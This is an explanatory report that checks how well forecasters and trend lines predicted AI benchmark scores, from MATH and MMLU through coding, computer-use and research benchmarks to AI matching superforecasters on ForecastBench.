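Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, after an hour's exercise with his research group. For MATH, he started from the rise from 6.9% to 50.3%, which he put at about 2.9 points a month. At that rate, the score would reach 85.1% after another year. He expected progress to slow, because scores on other benchmarks had often jumped early and then flattened, so he guessed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

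He also estimated the gains from specific improvements, such as a better method than voting or more training on mathematics. That approach gave about 71% too, assuming someone made a serious attempt. He then moved slightly towards the combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and settled on a median of 73%.

The actual result was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematical text. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance of a score that low or lower. For MMLU, his median was 82%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was at his 66th percentile but still 3.4 points below the expert level.

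The MATH result depended on the contest's rules. OpenAI had another method that scored about ten points higher, but its training data made it ineligible. In August 2023, GPT-4 reached 84.3% when it could run code. The rules excluded such tools because a calculator makes many competition problems much easier, and because the students in the human baseline had worked by hand. The same forecast could therefore be about right or much too low for the same model, depending on what help the model was allowed.

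Steinhardt ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about equal, ahead of the AI experts in a separate tournament. Next came the superforecasters in that tournament, who had strong records on general forecasting questions, and Hypermind came last. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but GPT-4's MMLU score was far above the range they had considered plausible. They had an extra month of information and could have read Steinhardt's warning that their MMLU forecast looked too low.

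The middle of that ranking was provisional because the experts and superforecasters had predicted scores for 2024 and 2030 but not for 2023. Steinhardt instead compared their forecasts with what Metaculus expected in 2023. The ranking also included his own forecasts and covered only two questions.

Even the best-placed forecasters turned out to be too cautious about the later years. In July 2022 the Metaculus medians for MATH were 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025, which put the Olympiad medallist's 90% some time after mid-2025. OpenAI's o1 model reached about 95% in September 2024, at least nine months earlier. A separate Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, closed on 1 January 2025 with a result of 94.8%. (The crowd's final forecast there was 95%, but by then the answer was already public.)

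### Experts, superforecasters and earlier tournaments

The separate tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022 and encouraged them to change one another's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that came due first. Four of the 38 were about AI performance, including one on QuALITY (a test of reading long passages) and one on when AI would win an Olympiad gold medal.

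| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-level performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters gave each result less than half the probability that experts did. Some of them seem to have missed Minerva at first. The 95th percentile of their initial MATH forecasts for 2024 was only 55%, less than five points above a score that AI had just reached. The experts did better but still considered these outcomes unlikely, giving them an average probability of about 25%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than there was by 2024, so their caution about AI was not part of a general tendency to underestimate technology.

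An earlier set of forecasts also underestimated benchmark scores. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The Metaculus forecasts were too low for benchmark scores but too high for the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress.

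Prieto also found no bias in the 34 resolved questions from a smaller series that Metaculus ran with leading forecasters and AI safety experts in late 2019 and early 2020. There were too few questions to examine benchmarks separately. A lack of bias across a mixed set of AI questions is therefore weak evidence that forecasters were right about benchmarks.

Researchers also underestimated how soon AI would gain some practical abilities. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine, but models did both within months. Forecasts in the 2016 version of the survey were reasonably accurate overall, though language abilities arrived earlier than expected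 and game-playing and robotics abilities arrived later.

### The GPT-3 trend line

Lukas Finnveden made a much more successful extrapolation the year before Steinhardt's contest. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used the published scores of eight models of different sizes, up to GPT-3, on benchmarks in 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and common sense. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the highest score he thought possible. Where a human score was available, he set the maximum about 5% above it, so his threshold was somewhat stricter than human parity.

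Finnveden plotted the scores against loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, rather than against time. He then used a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, to estimate how much computing power each level of loss would require. He could not tell from the data when progress would flatten, so he fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, and considered the S-shaped curves a better central guess.

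Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more training compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought an increase of five or six orders of magnitude, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, would more likely than not be enough. Better software and cheaper hardware might reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. One could infer a rough date of 2025 to 2030 from this, but Finnveden did not predict when anyone would spend the money.

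Finnveden first checked his forecast in April 2022, when Google published PaLM, which had used about eight times GPT-3's training compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, he found that the average score was right on the trend. PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, and below it on factual questions and on choosing the right ending for a passage. Finnveden noted that giving every category equal weight in the average was arbitrary. He also thought that two years of better algorithms should have put PaLM above a trend based on computing power alone, so he found the average score slightly disappointing.

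In May 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4, whose average score was again on the trend. It did better than expected on school science questions, worse on tests of pronouns and reading, and about as expected on everyday common sense. This was weaker evidence, because OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4's training compute was an outside estimate. Finnveden had also switched to a newer scaling law, which predicted better performance from the same compute. The relation between loss and scores had held, but the original conversion from loss to compute had overestimated how much compute was needed.

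Finnveden's trend line had far better data than the MATH line. Many of the scores were already well above guessing, and averaging over categories smoothed out surprises in any one of them. On two narrow skills, arithmetic and unscrambling words, the smaller models hardly improved with size and then the largest improved rapidly, so he chose not to fit straight lines to them. The MATH line rested on four models that scored below 7%, which gave no more information than the flat part of those curves.

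### Trends against judgement

The table compares forecasts by what they were based on. A plus sign means AI scored higher than predicted. The two trend forecasts for each benchmark in 2023 are steps in Steinhardt's reasoning, not his final answers. The Hypermind figures for 2023 are the medians in July 2022.

| Forecast | Basis | Predicted | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH with 540 billion parameters | Trend in model size | 10.2% | 50.3% | +40.1 |
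| MATH, June 2022, Hypermind | Judgement | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU, June 2022, Hypermind | Judgement | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| MATH, June 2023, past rate | Trend in time | 85.1% | 69.6% | −15.5 |
| MATH, June 2023, 60% of past rate | Trend with a judged slowdown | 71% | 69.6% | −1.4 |
| MATH, June 2023, Hypermind | Judgement | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 |
| MMLU, June 2023, past rate | Trend in time | 89% | 86.4% | −2.6 |
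| MMLU, June 2023, 75% of past rate | Trend with a judged slowdown | 85% | 86.4% | +1.4 |
| MMLU, June 2023, Hypermind | Judgement | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 |

Before Minerva, the extrapolation from model size and the forecasters' predictions for MATH had almost the same error. The benchmark was too new to have a series of scores over time, and both started from results near zero.

For 2023, continuing the past rate unchanged overestimated both benchmarks, by an average of about 9 points, while Hypermind's crowd underestimated both, by an average of about 10. The trends with a slowdown were far more accurate, but Steinhardt chose the amount of slowdown by judgement, and two close results could easily be luck. His MMLU calculation also started from 74.2%, the score he thought researchers could get by combining the strengths of two existing models. From the actual best score of 67.5%, the same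 rates would have given about 82% without a slowdown and 78% with one, both too low but still closer than Hypermind's 72.5%.

Across all 38 resolved questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. Most of the questions were not about AI, and many concerned slow-changing quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which makes a simple rule hard to beat. MATH scores, by contrast, changed suddenly, and in June 2022 a rule that extended the published record would have missed by even more than the forecasters did.

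## How did forecasts for coding, computer-use and research benchmarks turn out?

A trend line from February 2025 predicted that AI would score 90% on a leading coding benchmark around March 2026, and a model reached that score on 7 April. On benchmarks of hacking and machine-learning research, AI passed the thresholds about ten months or more before the dates predicted by the same method. In a large survey, the median forecasts of scores for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. The best-known forecast that came too early was from AI Futures Project, which expected 85% on the same coding benchmark by mid-2025, about nine months before a model reached it.

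Most of these benchmarks test agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions. OSWorld covers simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench is METR's set of machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 is the expert baseline. On GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with an experienced colleague's on tasks from 44 occupations.

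### Three dates from one method

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published dated forecasts for three of these benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of frontier models on Chatbot Arena, a website that calculates chess-style Elo ratings from users' votes on which of two answers is better. They then fitted an S-curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. Each forecast was therefore in effect a logit line whose slope came from two fits. This method had ranked second of six in their backtest.

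The forecast dates depended heavily on elicitation, meaning how well testers drew out a model's abilities. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models with a deliberately simple scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and returns the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made a low forecast from their own runs alone and a high one that added the best results from public leaderboards. The high forecast reached 90% around March 2026, and the low one reached it about 22 months later, in January 2028.

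The table shows the high-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. RE-Bench had no public high-elicitation results, so its forecast relied on scores METR collected with little elicitation. A plus sign means the predicted date was too early.

| Benchmark and threshold | Predicted date | 95% interval | Crossed | Error | Share of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 7 April 2026 | +1 month | 8% |
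| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | By 5 February 2026 | At least −10 months | At least 45% |
| RE-Bench, 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By the end of 2025 | At least −12 months | At least 55% |

Only RE-Bench's threshold is a human baseline. Pimpale and colleagues chose 90% on the other two as an arbitrary marker of strong performance.

The forecast date for SWE-bench Verified was more accurate than the curve used to produce it. The curve predicted 87% for January 2026, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. That score had risen only about nine points during the year, a pace that would have brought it to 90% around the end of 2026. Then Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 13 points above its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. On the logit scale, the best score rose by about 0.5 in 2025 and by 1.3 with this release. The forecast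 had been too high for more than a year before this single release made it nearly right.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, so a grader who counts only generally available models would choose a later crossing date. Some of the benchmark's solutions are also public, so the model may have memorised them. Anthropic found signs of this and rescored its models without the suspect problems. The main filter setting removed 8–15% of the problems on each of three related benchmarks and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Memorisation therefore explains little of the jump, although a loss of about four points would put the model back below 90%.

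On Cybench, the low and high forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%. By then Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 challenges Anthropic ran, or 82%, according to Planned Obsolescence. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, two months before the 95% interval began, solved all 35 challenges it was given. Anthropic had left out the other five of the 40 for technical reasons. If Opus 4.6 failed all five, it would score 87.5%, so the crossing depends on its solving at least one of them, which seems very likely.

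Anthropic also found that its graders had marked some correct solutions as wrong. With those errors fixed, Opus 4.5 scored 89% on the smaller set. It had therefore nearly reached the 90% threshold in late 2025, and the trend line had underestimated progress by even more than people could see at the time.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted a top RE-Bench score of 0.73 for January 2026. The actual record was 1.13, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although on only five of the seven tasks. An average of about 0.68 on the other two would have been enough for parity on the full set. The forecast's 95% interval for the date of parity contained the actual crossing, but it was nearly eight years wide.

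The expert baseline on RE-Bench is demanding. According to Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the median human attempt scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the top tenth scored about 1.22 or more. AI had reached 0.61 by the end of 2024. If parity had been defined as matching the median eight-hour attempt, the date to predict would have been in early 2025.

Lifland and Jurkovic made their own RE-Bench forecast in April 2025 by fitting an S-curve directly to the record scores over time. They assumed a ceiling of about 2 and concluded that AI would reach 1.5, which they treated as saturation, some time in 2026. On such a curve, going from 0.6 to 1 takes a little under half as long as going from 0.6 to 1.5, so AI would pass the expert baseline of 1 in roughly the second half of 2025, which fits what happened. They used the same type of curve as Pimpale and colleagues, but models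 in their data had 16 hours per task and were scored on the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic had warned that Pimpale and colleagues' data probably made that forecast too conservative.

Elicitation probably also explains why Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench Verified so much more accurately. By early 2025, many teams had spent months tuning scaffolds for that benchmark, and the high forecast included their results. Few had done the same for Cybench, where the high and low forecasts were only 11 points apart, or for RE-Bench. On those two, the easy gains from better elicitation came later and added to the growth the trend predicted. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because their data came almost entirely from models made before the new reasoning models, which use far more computing power while answering.

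Their intervals nonetheless extended much further on the late side than on the early side. They calculated the intervals by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. This measures how much the line depends on the particular models in the sample, but it cannot account for changes in how companies build or test models. Such changes caused both large errors, which were on the early side, where the intervals were short.

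### What 421 people expected for 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened the survey that produced the RE-Bench median of 1.1. Its forecasts count mainly as judgement. Epoch AI published the results for all five benchmarks. One of them, FrontierMath, is a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Some benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. A plus sign means AI scored higher than predicted.

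| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the survey medians were within four points of Pimpale and colleagues' high forecasts and erred in the same direction. On RE-Bench, the survey's error was only 0.03, compared with 0.40 for Pimpale and colleagues. Survey respondents could allow for the likelihood that someone would soon put more effort into the benchmark, whereas the trend line was based only on METR's scores.

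The FrontierMath forecast, apparently the survey's most accurate, was partly a coincidence. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled out in the combined median. The 24% starting score was also misleading because it came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose measurements decided the outcome, got at most 18.7% from o3. On Epoch AI's measurements alone, the score rose by 22 points, compared with the 16 or 17 implied by the table. The analyst who wrote up the results had expected a score clearly above 50% and attributed the error to overreacting to o3's sudden jump.

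Some respondents predicted a high score on SWE-bench Verified because, at 72%, progress seemed to be on the steep part of an S-curve and they expected it to rise quickly to a ceiling near 90%. Progress slowed instead. Epoch AI could not fully explain why, since only an estimated 5–10% of the problems were faulty and the models in its own runs had together solved 87% of the set. Mythos Preview passed the survey's forecast of 88% in April 2026, a little over three months late. The apparent limit of 87% had depended partly on the test setup. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly in February 2026 when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and raised its token limits (the amount of text a model may process).

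The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Epoch AI identified two likely causes from the few dozen written explanations. Many respondents based their forecasts on how hard the challenges seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because such scores would attract scrutiny, but Anthropic published them. Forecasting a frontier score also involves predicting what companies will choose to test and announce.

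The uncertainty estimates were good. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and an average of 81% of those intervals contained the result across the five benchmarks, ranging from 70% (Cybench) to 87% (SWE-bench Verified). This is much weaker evidence of good calibration than hundreds of separate outcomes would be, because only about 130 to 150 people gave valid intervals for each question and they were all predicting the same five numbers.

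The respondents weren't typical. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Expecting fast progress doesn't seem to explain the group's good results. Epoch AI compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and the later group scored slightly better, though the difference was well within chance. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher behind Planned Obsolescence, finished third despite overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

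The 2026 survey closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its benchmark forecasts are for the end of the year, so it is too early to grade them.

### When OSWorld scores passed the human figure

OSWorld reports a human score of 72.36%. AI had passed it by the end of 2025, with the 72.6% in the survey table. The lead of 0.24 points is equivalent to less than one of the benchmark's 361 tasks.

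That result was recorded late. Epoch AI first gave the year-end score as 66.3%. Its later correction doubled the survey's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also used 66.3% and said AI was still about six points below human performance. Anyone relying on that figure would have placed parity in 2026.

Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in February 2026, again beating the human figure by about one task. By April, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% and Mythos Preview 79.6%, which is about 26 tasks above the human figure. A cautious grader might therefore date parity to early 2026 instead of December 2025.

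The survey median implied a gain of 35.5 points in a year. At that rate, AI would have covered the last 12 points to the human figure by roughly early May 2026, about four months later than it actually did.

OSWorld scores are hard to compare over time. The benchmark's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. The human score comes from the original version, while later AI scores come from a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. Companies have not always distinguished between the two. One day after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected every mention of "OSWorld" in its *System Card* (2026) to "OSWorld-Verified".

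### Forecasts that came too early

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in April 2025, forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score at that point was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and no model reached 85% until Mythos Preview in April 2026. The forecast was made about three months ahead and was about nine months too early, an error of 300% of its lead time. It counts as judgement because the scenario did not present it as the output of a fitted curve.

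How far progress fell short of the forecast depends on the starting score. AI Futures Project measured from 72% and found a gain of 2.5 points where 13 were predicted, about a fifth of the expected pace. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, an outside check from the same summer, started from about 65% and found a ten-point rise to 75%, half the expected pace. The two estimates differ mostly because some of the early scores allowed a model several attempts in parallel and others did not. Anthropic had reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 with parallel attempts in May 2025, so even the most generous comparison leaves the forecast about five points too high.

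The scenario did better on OSWorld, for which it predicted 65% by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, only weeks late. Its evidence for OSWorld was the score of a system built on GPT-5 that ran each task ten times and selected the best attempt. That score was on OSWorld-Verified, whereas the prediction was for the original benchmark.

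Three AI Futures Project staff members showed a similar pattern in the AI Digest survey, where they ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They gained most over other forecasters on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. Their worst benchmark forecasts were on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. Their general expectation of rapid progress helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others, and it gave them no way to tell in advance where it would help.

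Another early forecast concerned Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, when the best models scored below 10%, and thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year. They cited the speed of recent progress but did not fit a curve, and the 50% threshold was not a human baseline.

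Without tools, models were still short of that score in early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%, Opus 4.6 40.0% and GPT-5.4 39.8%, according to Anthropic. Mythos Preview then scored 56.8% in April, just over three months after the suggested date. That error is about 28% of the lead time, so the suggestion narrowly passes the 30% test.

Tools change the answer. With web search and the ability to run code, all three of the earlier models scored between 51% and 54%. The company xAI had announced just over 50% for Grok 4 Heavy as early as July 2025, but only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues did not specify whether tools were allowed, so the suggestion was either five months too cautious or three months too optimistic. (By November 2026 the best score with tools in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* was 74.2%.)

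### Expert parity on GDPval

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in late September 2025 that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. His blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, extended the trends in the length of tasks AI can complete and in scores on GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI had published days earlier.

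OpenAI built GDPval from tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew from their own work, such as drafting legal briefs and engineering plans. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties, so 50% is the natural threshold for parity. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, and OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored 38.8%.

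OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than eleven weeks after Schrittwieser's post and more than a year before the deadline. His prediction was correct but very safe, since Opus 4.1 was less than three points below the threshold when he made it. If one treats the end of 2026 as his central estimate, it was too late by over 80% of the lead time.

Counting ties in the model's favour makes the threshold easier to reach. A model that won 30% of comparisons, tied 20% and lost 50% would score 50%, despite losing far more often than it won. This matters little for GPT-5.2, because the professionals won only 29.1% of the comparisons and could have remained ahead only if more than 40% had been ties. A more serious concern is that OpenAI designed the benchmark, ran the comparisons and was announcing its own product. Schrittwieser's prediction was also broader than the benchmark,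 which covers only computer-based work and gives the model full instructions at the start.

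## Did AI match expert forecasters when the trend line said it would?

AI probably matched expert forecasters on one benchmark about four months earlier than the trend line predicted. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026 it reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the experts. However, the experts had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the AI systems that caught up used tools that the models used to fit the trend line did not have.

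### How ForecastBench compares people and AI

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced a benchmark that asks for the probabilities of future events, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The institute releases new questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

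Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The benchmark has two types of question, which count equally. Software uses public statistics to generate the dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average. The market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

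The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. In July 2024, 39 of them spent nine days on 200 questions. Each started alone with 20 questions, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. An average of eight people answered each question, and the institute used their median forecast. The superforecasters scored 0.096, a sample of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

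Karger and colleagues also estimated by extrapolation that a model would match the superforecasters at a Chatbot Arena rating of 1406, or with about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The top of the 95% interval for compute was nearly 900 times the bottom, and they did not give a date for either estimate.

Newer models answer different questions than the superforecasters did, so the institute later began adjusting scores for difficulty. For market questions, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how well forecasters did. After this adjustment, the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts scored 0.081.

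### The predicted dates

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published the forecast in October 2025. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the best AI score was improving by 0.016 a year. The time needed to close the gap was therefore

(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years

That gives May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, or early 2027 if counted from the forecast's publication. The published date of November 2026 falls between the two because it came from a straight line through several record-setting models, and GPT-4.5 was about half a year ahead of that line.

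The institute revised its projected dates twice before parity. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) gave the January 2026 figures, and *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gave the March figures.

| Forecast published | Overall parity | 95% interval | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
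| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2026, Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 | – | – |
| March 2026, Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 | – | – |

The overall date is later than the dates for both types of question because overall parity requires a single system that does well on both. In October, OpenAI's o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was best on market questions.

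Between January and March, the projected date of overall parity moved four months later, although the same two AI entries still led and were still 0.017 behind the superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues did not explain the change. Small revisions to scores could have caused it, since at an improvement rate of 0.016 a year, an error of 0.005 moves the date by nearly four months.

The other two months came from a new scale, the Brier Index, defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Steady improvement in the Brier score becomes accelerating improvement on the index, so a straight line fitted to the index reaches the expert level later. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress was more linear on one scale than on the other. They also warned that their intervals covered uncertainty in fitting a straight line but not the possibility that progress would stop being linear.

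### The results in 2026

AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published that July. The overall result came from testing whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. The system from Cassi, an AI forecasting company, had a p-value of 0.41. Two xAI entries had 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

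A high p-value can mean that there is too little data to detect a difference, so these values do not prove that the scores were equal. They suggest that Cassi was still slightly behind overall, because the test was one-sided and a system ahead of the superforecasters would normally have had a value above 0.5. The trend line had predicted when the scores would be equal, which is stricter than having no statistically detectable difference.

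Cassi's system outscored the superforecasters on market questions, the first time any AI had done so. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the benchmark's data, dated the crossing to 29 June. By August, Cassi had 76.6 on the Brier Index for these questions and the superforecasters had 75.6.

An earlier claim of parity would have put the date outside the forecast's interval. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025) described a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). But the team ran the system after the answers were known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by Metaculus, noted that a system tested this way can find leaked answers when it searches the web. Alur and colleagues had measured such leaks in 1.65% of search results.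 Their live test had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters, so it could not establish whether the system had reached parity with them.

Most judgement-based forecasts gave later dates. Bastani and colleagues contrasted the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the human score is a stricter test than matching it, so July's result does not yet prove those dates wrong.

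### Did the trend cover systems with tools?

The October trend line used scores from ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, where the rules allow tools, extra training and combinations of models. But the institute was only then opening that leaderboard to outside teams, and the models used to calculate the trend had basic prompts and no access to news. Bastani and colleagues warned that better-equipped systems would probably score higher. The July leaders therefore met the forecast's definition of an AI system, but the data used for the forecast included no similar systems.

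xAI's early entry was fairly simple. Its model could search the web and run code, and the team averaged eight forecasts for each question. Cassi's system broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information, collected forecasts from several models and had another model review their reasoning. If the result differed greatly from the market price, a model could reconsider it. In January this last step alone improved the score by nearly 0.01, equivalent to about seven months of progress on the trend line.

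Other estimates of the advantage from such additions are similar. The Metaculus review put it at nine months of progress in the underlying models, based on a tournament from autumn 2025. In November 2026 the writer Scott Alexander estimated that ordinary models were about six months behind specialised systems and would match top humans by the end of the year (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Adding six to nine months to July 2026 would put parity for models without these additions between January and April 2027. The original date would then have been two to five months too early instead of four months too late. This correction is only rough because the estimates come from different tests.

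### The human scores from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the institute was comparing improving machines with a two-year-old human score. Its *Not So Fast* argued that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. That criticism is only partly fair, because the 2024 round included a group stage, though the groups were small. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, noted that even the company's basic service uses at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the benchmark's average.

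Another objection is that the comparison is unfair to AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that it compared a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. Cassi's system combines several models, so comparing it with a crowd is fairer. The threshold was therefore lower than the best score a superforecaster team could achieve, but probably higher than a typical superforecaster's score.

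The difficulty adjustment adds uncertainty. In October 2025 GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the institute had to compare them through other models. It acknowledged in July that this comparison grows less reliable over time. When Dominus adjusted for the mix of market questions the superforecasters had answered, their average advantage over the market price rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so an unusual mix of questions does not explain Cassi's result.

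The superforecasters' published score on market questions also changed, from 80.3 on the Brier Index in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were the same. The institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to everyone's adjusted score before converting it to the index, and that average had risen by 37%. The increase lowers every index score and narrows the gaps between them, but it can't put Cassi ahead of the superforecasters, since both receive the same addition.

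### Repeated entries

Developers can enter many systems, while the superforecasters took part once. One respondent to the February survey warned that, given enough attempts, an AI would eventually pass the human score by chance. Something like this happened on a preliminary leaderboard covering only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more answers came in.

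The institute waits 50 days before adding a system to the tournament leaderboard, so that enough questions have answers. In July it acknowledged that scores could still shift. Waiting reduces the noise in each score, but it does not correct for choosing the best of several hundred entries. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 may therefore make the system look slightly closer to the superforecasters than it was.

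Chance is a less convincing explanation for the broader pattern. By July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and the leading systems on the tournament leaderboard came from three different companies. One lucky score would not produce those results, though the entries are not independent, since many use similar models and answer the same questions.

### Access to market prices

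On market questions, tournament models' prompts include the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and 26 of 122 were identical to them. Good Judgment objected in July that nobody had checked whether the new leading models were doing the same.

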